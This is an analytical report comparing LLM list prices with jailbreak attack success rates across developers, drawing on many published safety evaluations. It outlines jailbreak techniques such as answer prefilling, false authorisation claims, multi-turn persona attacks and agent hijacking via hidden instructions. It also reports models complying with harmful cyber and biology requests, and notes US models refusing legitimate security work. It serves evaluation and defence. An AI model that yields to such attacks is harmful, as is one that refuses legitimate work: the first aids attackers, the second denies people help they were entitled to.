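# Model price and jailbreak robustness: what comparisons across AI developers show

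## How price and jailbreak robustness are measured

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer, in response to written instructions. Companies charge for them by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that analyse data, lists prices from October 2026. The cheapest model charged $0.06 for a million tokens of input and the most expensive $10, while the same amount of output cost between $0.40 and $50. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to give harmful help it would otherwise refuse, and a model's robustness is its resistance to jailbreaks.

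Price influences which models people use, so it matters whether cheap models are less robust than expensive ones. In a joint report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that cost, customization and near-frontier performance were driving American companies towards Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The committee also warned that these models' security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect.

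The claim that cheaper models are weaker can mean that jailbreaks succeed more often, on average, against models with lower prices. Comparing prices with test results can support or undermine this claim about correlation. The claim can also mean that a low price causes the weakness, for instance because a developer who sells cheaply spends little on safety training. The correlation may be enough for a company choosing a model from a price list, but a developer deciding whether more spending would help needs to know the cause. No published study appears to regress attack success on price across developers, so the evidence has to come from safety tests and price lists published for other purposes.

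### Safeguards, developers and hosts

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes safeguards as the technical measures that stop a model from producing dangerous output even when someone is trying to extract it. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the model's parameters, so they remain part of the model wherever it runs. System-level safeguards include filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

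Who runs the system-level safeguards depends on how customers reach the model. A closed model is available only through services that its developer controls. The developer, another company or the customer can host an open-weight model, and the host decides which filters to add, if any.

A safety test can measure a model's trained refusals alone or together with the filters its developer adds. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's testing centre for AI models. By October 2026 it was abbreviated CAISSI, as in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese developer's open-weight model and ran it on its own servers without extra filters, as a customer hosting the model might. It tested the closed US models with the safeguards that the public gets.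 GLM-5.2 therefore had only its trained refusals, while the US models also had filters. CAISI cautioned that tests through Z.ai's own service or another host's might give different results, especially on safeguards. It also noted that anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, so its figures set only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### Counting successful attacks

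The usual measure of a jailbreak's success is the attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, break the procedure into parts. A tester starts with a set of harmful requests and applies an attack, which rewrites each request or changes the system's settings. The model responds, and a grader judges whether the response meets the criteria for success. The grader may be a person, another language model or a simple search for certain phrases. A lower ASR means a more robust model, under that attack and that grader.

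The count also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. The *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 6.7% per attempt would produce that result, since 1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ is about 0.5. A tester who allowed one attempt could therefore report 7% for the same model that another tester, allowing ten, correctly reported at 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such figures estimate different quantities, so comparing them does not show which system is safer.

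A related measure, the harmful-compliance rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, with or without a jailbreak. In its cyber test of GLM-5.2, CAISI gave each model 30 malicious requests, first without a jailbreak and then with one, and counted the responses that model graders scored as fully compliant. The requests without a jailbreak measured how much the refusal training covered. For the jailbroken requests, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the one that worked best on each model, which gives a higher rate than averaging over all 30. It separately scored how much relevant detail the responses contained, because a jailbroken model may comply but give little useful information.

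CAISI's requests were single-turn, meaning one prompt and one response. In a multi-turn test, the attacker holds a conversation and adapts to the replies. Some testers instead look for a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI's threshold is more than 75% of those requests.

### What a model costs

The simplest measure of price is the list price, which hosts publish per million tokens, usually with separate rates for input and output. The two rates can be added to give a single number for ranking models. The table shows this sum for prices that the programmer Simon Willison collected in April 2026.

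| Model | Developer | Input ($) | Output ($) | Sum ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Google | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.74 | 3.48 | 5.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 0.75 | 4.50 | 5.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
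| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 2.00 | 12.00 | 14.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.50 | 15.00 | 17.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 3.00 | 15.00 | 18.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 5.00 | 25.00 | 30.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 5.00 | 30.00 | 35.00 |

The most expensive model costs 83 times as much as the cheapest. Much of this variation is within single companies. For example, the most expensive of OpenAI's four models costs 24 times as much as the cheapest.

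List prices also change. In May 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, permanently cut the price of V4 Pro to a quarter of the original, as Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) reported. This lowered the sum to about $1.31. DeepSeek (2026) also announced new rates that took effect on 16 August, alongside an upgraded version of the model. On DeepSeek's price list, *Models & Pricing*, the sum is now $5.28 during 35 peak hours a week and $2.64 at other times. Pairing a jailbreak test from early May with a price from June would therefore show the model at a quarter of its price at the time of the test.

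An open-weight model may have several list prices at once. DeepSeek charged $0.14 and $0.28 for V4 Flash in April 2026, while Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* listed the same model at $0.09 and $0.18, and at about half that for customers willing to wait up to a day. Customers can also run the weights themselves, in which case there is no list price. The download may be free, but they pay for the hardware, and the cost per token depends on how fully they use it.

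Two models with nearly the same list price can cost different amounts per task, because the number of tokens a task takes varies from model to model. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) looked for a US model to compare it with, excluding those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained. The two models were close in ability, at 800 and 749 on CAISI's capability scale, and their list prices add up to $5.22 and $5.25. CAISI then measured the cost of running each model on the tasks that both solved, across seven benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of them, and its cost ranged from 53% below that of GPT-5.4 mini to 41% above it.

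The mix of input and output tokens accounts for part of this range. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost more than GPT-5.4 mini for input and less for output. A job with nine million tokens of new input and one million of output would cost $19.14 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and $11.25 on GPT-5.4 mini. A job with one million tokens of new input and nine million of output would cost $33.06 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and $41.25 on GPT-5.4 mini. Hosts also discount cached input, which is text they have recently processed and can reuse. DeepSeek's cached rate was $0.0145 per million tokens, about a fifth of OpenAI's $0.075, which gives DeepSeek an advantage in long tasks where an agent resends the same material at every step.

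Some analysts account for the mix of token types in the price. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and tracks their prices, weights cached input, new input and output in the ratio 7:2:1 in its *Benchmarking Methodology*. Applied to the prices that CAISI used, this formula gives $0.71 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $0.65 for GPT-5.4 mini. This makes DeepSeek 8% more expensive, although it is marginally cheaper by the simple sum.

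The cost of a query depends on the number of tokens as well as the mix. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and hosts bill it as output. In the runs that *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) examined, reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens. A model with a low price per token can therefore cost more to use if it generates more tokens. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of software that assigns each query to a suitable model, Qwen-3.5-9B had the same input price as GPT-5-nano and a lower output price, yet cost 29% more per query. *MALBO* (2025) reports that running a whole set of benchmarks cost $934 with Qwen-3, more than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a higher price per token. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* likewise found, in September 2025, that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable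 US model.

List prices are still useful despite these reversals. In *Switchcraft*, only the two cheapest of the eight models changed places. Large gaps in list price also usually remain when cost is measured per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a benchmark task in June at $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.99 for GPT-5.5 and $1.78 for Claude Opus 4.8. Cost per task also has a weakness, which is that it depends on the tasks and on the software around the model. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, GPT-5.5 cost $0.34 per task in the basic set-up and $2.67 when the agent condensed its working history as it ran. List price is cruder, but it is public for most models on sale. It is adequate for telling a $1 model from a $30 one, but not for reliably ranking models with similar prices.

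Some dollar figures that safety testers publish measure something other than a model's price. FAR.AI's "price to break" estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The "Cost of Security" in F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* relates the cost of running a model to its security score.

### Rank correlation and confounders

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) measures how closely the ranking of models by price matches their ranking by ASR. It runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. It suits prices because it uses only the order, so one very expensive model cannot dominate the result. The five models below are invented. Rank 1 is the cheapest model in the price ranking and the least robust in the ASR ranking.

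| Model | Access | Price ($) | ASR | Price rank | Robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open | 1 | 70% | 1 | 2 |
| B | Open | 2 | 80% | 2 | 1 |
| C | Closed | 8 | 30% | 3 | 5 |
| D | Closed | 15 | 40% | 4 | 3 |
| E | Closed | 30 | 35% | 5 | 4 |

For *n* models without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here the differences are −1, 1, −2, 1 and 1. Their squares sum to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. A positive correlation between price and robustness means cheaper models tend to be less robust. Correlating price with ASR instead would give −0.6 for the same data, because a high ASR means low robustness.

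A ρ of 0.6 from five models is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a value at least that high about one time in six (21 of the 120 possible orderings). Ranking also ignores the size of price gaps, so a gap of three cents counts the same as one of twenty dollars. Two models as close in price as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini can swap ranks when the analyst changes the measure of price, which changes ρ.

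Even a strong correlation between price and robustness would not establish the cause. A confounder is a third factor, related to both, that can produce a correlation between them. In the invented table, the confounder is access, meaning whether a model is open or closed. The cheaper of the two open models is the more robust, and the cheapest of the three closed models is the most robust. Price and robustness rise together across all five models only because the open models are both cheap and easy to jailbreak. Comparing open models with each other and closed models with each other reveals this, but it leaves very few models in each group.

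List price can hardly be a direct cause of weakness in any case. When DeepSeek cut V4 Pro's price by three quarters, the cut itself changed nothing in the model's parameters. A causal claim has to concern something behind the low price, such as a smaller model or a smaller safety budget, and it has to hold up against four confounders:

- **Open or closed access.** Rival hosts can undercut one another on the same open-weight model, and the downloaded weights come without the developer's filters.
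- **Model age.** Prices change after release, and both attacks and defences develop over time.
- **The developer.** Each company has its own pricing and its own safety practice, so five models from one cheap developer may amount to little more than one observation.
- **The evaluator.** Testers choose different models, attacks and graders. If one team runs strong attacks on mostly cheap models and another runs weak attacks on mostly expensive ones, pooling their results will make price look protective even where it has no effect.

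## Head-to-head tests of Chinese open-weight and US models

Several published tests compare Chinese open-weight models with US models, most of which are closed. The Chinese models are usually cheaper, so these tests are useful for checking whether price and robustness are linked. They are less useful for explaining any link, because the two groups also have different developers and mostly differ in whether their weights are open.

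A model can fail such a test by refusing a plain harmful request but complying when a jailbreak is used, or by complying with the plain request, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary. Some of the models below do well on one kind of request and badly on the other.

### DeepSeek's models in 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Cisco, a networking and security company, tested it the same month. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. An automated program searched for a jailbreak for each prompt. Software detected refusals, and people helped verify the jailbreaks.

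The program succeeded on all 50 prompts against R1, an ASR of 100%. SecurityWeek reported 26% for OpenAI's o1 (Cisco tested the preview version) and between 36% and 96% for the other models. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reported the 36% rate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Futurism's *DeepSeek failed every security test* reported the 96% rate for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the US company Meta. A reader's comment under Cisco's post put OpenAI's GPT-4o at 86%, more than three times the rate for o1-preview.

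R1 was much cheaper to use than o1-preview, so this pair fits the claim that cheaper models are less robust. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers; chain-of-thought self-evaluation, in which the model checks its own written reasoning; and distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one.

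Cisco's test cannot show whether any of these methods weakened R1, because the models it compared also differed in their training data, safety training and many other ways. To isolate the effect of cheap training, a developer would have to train one version of a model with the cheap methods and another with conventional ones, give both the same safety training, and then attack both.

The other scores also fit the suggestion badly. Llama 3.1 came from a different developer and was not a reasoning model, yet the program failed on only two of its 50 prompts. That is too few to separate it from R1, because if two equally weak models had two failed attacks between them, both failures would fall on the same model about half the time. The other reasoning model in the test, o1-preview, had the lowest ASR. Cisco's post says DeepSeek used distillation to make smaller models out of R1, so distillation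 is a poor explanation for a weakness in R1 itself. One reader's simpler explanation was that DeepSeek put little effort into safety, which could produce the same 100% ASR however much the rest of the training cost.

In September 2025, CAISI carried out a broader evaluation that compared R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST reported that, with a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gave ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the US models, on requests that included phishing and malware. NIST's figure for R1-0528 is just below TechRepublic's range for DeepSeek.

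This gap is too large to attribute to a small sample and more consistent than the one in Cisco's test, where Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1. One of the US models, gpt-oss, also has open weights, so if it fell within the 5% to 12% range, open weights alone cannot explain DeepSeek's result.

The same evaluation contradicts a simple link between price and robustness. GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1, DeepSeek's best model, for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. (NIST gave the percentage, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) named the US model.) NIST called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so V3.1 was presumably no more robust than R1-0528, which had a 94% jailbreak rate. The less robust model therefore cost more for similar work.

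CAISI found that by the following spring, DeepSeek V4 Pro usually cost less than the comparable US model. If price determined robustness, V4 Pro should have been weaker against jailbreaks than its predecessors, but those models had already failed almost completely, so there was little room for a decline.

### Jailbreak tests of the 2026 models

For FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service. Their requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every request that they made directly. They then tried three attacks:

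| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for an earlier model, DeepSeek V3.2 | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authorisation | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Text inserted at the start of the model's answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Success rates ranged from 98% to 100% in every subject area. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, and gave detailed answers.

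Struppek and colleagues state neither how many prompts they used nor how they graded the answers. If the 99.6% rate pools all attempts, there were at least 223, so the sample was probably larger than Cisco's. The 100% for the public jailbreak is the most informative of the three results, because that jailbreak had already circulated on social media and worked on the new model without changes. DeepSeek had apparently not trained V4 Pro to resist an attack that was known to work on its predecessor. Adding known jailbreaks to safety training need not be expensive, so this omission is only weak evidence that a low budget made the model vulnerable.

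The test included no US model, so it shows that V4 Pro is weak but not that it is weaker than its US competitors. FAR.AI also broke two closed US models in July, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for under $300 each, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. GPT-5.4 mini would have been the most useful comparison for the question of price, because its list price at the time was almost exactly the same as V4 Pro's. No published test appears to have tried the same jailbreaks on both.

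CAISI compared Chinese and US models in its July assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The other Chinese models were DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and the US models were GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus. GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious cyber requests, even under the most effective public jailbreak. The jailbreak also tended to reduce the relevant detail in the answers, so an attacker would often have got more by asking directly.

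GLM-5.2 did worse on biology. It answered more of the sensitive questions than the US models did, with and without a jailbreak, and gave more detail. It still answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more useful help to an attacker.

GLM-5.2's cyber result, achieved without added filters, is the clearest evidence among these tests that not all Chinese open-weight models are vulnerable to simple jailbreaks. But the test used 30 requests, so each one counts for 3.3 percentage points and small differences between models mean little. CAISI also used jailbreaks that were already public. An attacker who developed a new one for GLM-5.2 might do much better, as FAR.AI's testers did with modest effort against V4 Pro.

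A small audit in August ranked models by robustness in what looks like the reverse of the usual order. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested four models on StrongREJECT, a fixed set of adversarial prompts, and scored their answers against a rubric. A lower score means a more robust model.

| Model | Developer | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 0.032 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 0.048 |
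| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.203 |

V4 Pro scored best in Agarwal's test and Claude Sonnet 4.6 worst, although Sonnet's list price was more than three times V4 Pro's even before DeepSeek's price cut. This result conflicts with FAR.AI's less than it appears to, because a fixed set of prompts measures resistance only to the attacks in the set, and V4 Pro had also refused every direct request in FAR.AI's test. A model can reliably refuse familiar prompts and still fail against an attack its training did not cover. FAR.AI's attacks are closer to what a determined attacker would do, so they are the better guide to worst-case robustness, while Agarwal's scores are more relevant to casual misuse.

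Agarwal's audit also shows how much the host can change a result. In a separate test of refusals, Kimi K3 refused 86.5% of unsafe requests and 4% of harmless ones when another company hosted it without a filter. Through Moonshot's own service, the figures were 98% and 70%. Moonshot's filter therefore stopped most of the unsafe requests that the model alone would have answered, but it also blocked most of the harmless ones.

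Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgraded model, before releasing it in October 2026. The cut lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Unlike a refusal, this safeguard limits what the model can do for an attacker who has got past the refusals, and nobody can undo it with a prompt.

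Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals were as easy to bypass as DeepSeek's. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When they wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The attack requires the user to write part of the model's answer, either through a service that allows this or by running the weights themselves.

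### Requests that models never refused

GLM-5.2's good results on cyber requests did not extend to practical hacking work. CAISI also gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model acts as an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before a refusal or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model that refused one in four such tasks would have only about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten.

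According to CAISI, the safeguards respond to overtly malicious wording. Each of its 30 cyber requests clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. But security researchers also develop exploits as part of their ordinary work, and a request for one need not mention a victim. An attacker could therefore avoid GLM-5.2's refusals by leaving out the reason for the request, which takes no skill and would not count as a jailbreak in most tests.

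SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found the same pattern on a wider range of tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the cyber benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 looks well protected in CAISI's results on malicious cyber requests but unprotected in SaferAI's results. These results can both be right because the testers asked for different things.

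*Guardrails Under Test*, a pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism, directly measured how wording affects compliance. It reports nearly 2,500 graded responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to single prompts without jailbreaks. Each prompt came in three versions, with a harmful, neutral or research purpose. The models complied with 17% of requests that stated an intent to cause harm and with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. In 15% of all responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous but still supplied the content, so a grader that checked only for warnings would have counted these responses as refusals.

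The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) encountered few refusals when it measured the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the tests as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code), but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

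Moonshot's Kimi K3 behaved similarly in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that, even without jailbreaks, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. The two institutes switched off the US models' filters to measure those models' full ability, so the assessment cannot show whether the US models would have refused the same tasks in normal use.

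The risk from a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests depends on how capable it is. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small and weakly defended systems without human help once it had access to the network.

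Refusing more is not always better. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after US models declined to help. A test that counts only refusals would count those refusals in the US models' favor. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index covering 56 models in December that is meant to correct for this. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals.

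### Differences among the Chinese developers

The table shows the main results by model and type of request. A dash means no published test appears to cover that combination.

| Model | Direct malicious requests | Requests with a jailbreak | Hacking tasks without a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Refused all | Complied with 98–100% | Refused occasionally |
| GLM-5.2 | Refused most (cyber) | Refused most (cyber) | Refused none |
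| Kimi K3 | Refused 86.5% (no filter) | Scored 0.048 on StrongREJECT | Attempted them |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Complied with 0.3% | Complied with up to 99.4% | — |

The models look most alike on hacking tasks, which they rarely or never refused. Results varied most under jailbreaks, but much of that variation may come from differences between the testers. FAR.AI attacked V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro and almost completely bypassed the safeguards of both. CAISI tried public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2 and mostly failed to get it to comply with cyber requests. The table alone cannot show whether FAR.AI's attacks would have worked on GLM-5.2.

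CAISI's own comparison is firmer because it ran the same tests on the Chinese models. It judged GLM-5.2 "potentially more robust" against jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models. It reached the same judgement on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an agent reads while working for someone else. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. In 2025, by contrast, agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those on leading US models to follow hidden instructions.

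The difference can be even larger on direct requests. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, ranked near the top in the *Guardrails Under Test* pilot, just behind Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The pilot used no jailbreaks, so the ranking reflects how readily the models refuse direct requests. Still, the ranking is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese developers as a group neglect refusal training.

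Prices also vary widely. UK AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens in its simulated network attack would cost $1.19 for V4 Pro and $46 for GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed. By these estimates, GLM-5.2 was about 39 times as expensive as V4 Pro, and CAISI judged it probably more resistant to jailbreaks. This fits the claim that cheaper models are less robust, but it is only one pair of models from two companies. On hacking tasks, only the cheaper model occasionally refused, which is slight evidence against the claim.

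### Models that could separate price from country

In most of these tests, the cheap models are Chinese and have open weights, while the expensive ones are American and closed. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is an exception because it is cheap, American and open-weight. Its list price on Amazon's cloud service is $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*. Amazon (2026) reports that on its internal coding test, Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task, compared with $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

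No independent jailbreak test of Ergo appears to have been published in the few days since its release. A useful test would run the same attacks on Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with both models on the tester's own servers without filters. Price and access would then be nearly equal. If Ergo resisted the attacks and Kimi did not, low price could not explain Kimi's failure, and the developer's safety training would be the more likely explanation. If both failed, either price or open weights could explain the result, and the tester would need an expensive open-weight model or a cheap closed one to tell the two explanations apart.

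Testing Alibaba's Qwen4-Max would also help separate the effect of a model's country of origin from the effect of open weights. Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba had launched it without releasing its weights, so it is a Chinese model with closed weights, like a typical US model. No published jailbreak test appears to cover it either.

Two American open-weight models have ranked at or near the bottom in tests of robustness. In Cisco's test, Llama 3.1 came within two prompts of R1. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition from 16 to 27 November 2026 in which 4,508 people tried to break the safeguards of anonymous models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the easiest of 24 models to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding, compared with 2.8% across the whole competition. The two tests took place nearly two years apart and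 involved different attacks.

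## Comparisons among closed models at different prices

In most of the tests above, the cheap models were open and the expensive ones closed, so it is hard to separate the effect of price from the effect of access. Tests of closed models alone avoid this problem because access is the same for every model. In Cisco's test of closed models, described below, the most expensive models cost about 170 times as much as the cheapest, so any effect of price apart from access should be visible.

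Using one tester's results also removes the evaluator as a confounder, which leaves the age of the models and the practices of their developers.

### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

*Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study by Conley and Chang (2026), tested 15 closed models from five developers. The total counts Grok 4.1 Fast twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Each model received the same 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn test consisted of 1,456 conversations containing 6,986 attacks, or about 466 attacks per model. In these conversations, the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona, split a task into parts or escalate gradually.

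The multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. Conversations contained almost five attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack is probably higher. Conley and Chang chose many of their prompts because they were known to work well, so the rates are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often ordinary misuse succeeds. They also tested the models without the extra instructions and filters that a business might add to its own product.

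The table orders the models by list price. The prices of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from Willison's April list. The other ten are launch prices that have not been confirmed against the developers' May price lists, so the order is more reliable than the exact amounts.

| Model | Developer | Input plus output price ($) | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
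| Nova Micro | Amazon | 0.18 | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 0.30 | 28.87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 0.70 | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 0.70 | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | 1.45 | 12.61% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 2.80 | 7.89% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 5.25 | 12.18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 6.00 | 13.53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 14.00 | 73.35% |
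| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 15.75 | 23.50% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 17.50 | 24.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 18.00 | 12.97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 18.00 | 13.36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 30.00 | 11.16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 30.00 | 16.20% |

The most and least robust models were both cheap. Nova 2 Lite was the most robust, at less than a tenth of the price of Claude Opus, and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning was the least robust. Gemini 3 Pro cost 20 times as much as Grok 4.1 Fast and was the second least robust.

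ASR varied less among the expensive models. It ranged from 11% to 25% for the six models that cost more than $15, and from 8% to 88% for the six that cost less than $3. But the six expensive models all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so their consistency may reflect those two companies' safety work.

Six models in the table have ASRs between 11.16% and 13.53%, too close to rank reliably. With 466 attacks, an ASR near 12% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and more if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. The six models range in price from $1.45 for GPT-5.4 Nano to $30 for Claude Opus 4.5, so a twentyfold difference in price made no detectable difference to their robustness.

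### The correlation between price and multi-turn robustness

Conley and Chang did not compare their results with prices, so the correlations below were calculated for this report from the table. Models are ranked in the same direction as in the invented example above, and models with the same price each get the average of their ranks.

The squared differences between the price and robustness rankings sum to 325.5. For 15 models, ρ = 1 − (6 × 325.5) / (15 × 224), which is 0.42, so more expensive models tended to be more robust. The correlation is below the 0.52 needed for significance at the 5% level, and random orderings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in eight.

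The result also depends heavily on a few models:

| Models included | Number | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.42 |
| Without the five Claude models | 10 | 0.33 |
| Without Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 14 | 0.32 |
| Without Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 0.50 |

Anthropic's models are mostly expensive and all fairly robust, so they account for part of the correlation. Counting Grok 4.1 Fast once instead of twice also weakens the correlation, while removing Gemini 3 Pro strengthens it. None of these versions is statistically significant at the 5% level. The data are compatible with either a moderate link between price and robustness or no link.

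Comparing models from the same company controls for the developer, and the relationship between price and ASR differed among the three companies with at least three models in the test. OpenAI's two cheapest models had about half the ASR of its two most expensive ones. Anthropic's five models had similar ASRs, and of its two $30 models, one had the lowest and the other the highest. Amazon's most expensive model, Nova 2 Lite, was by far its most robust, but it is also newer than the other two, so its age could explain the difference.

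### Why single-turn results look different

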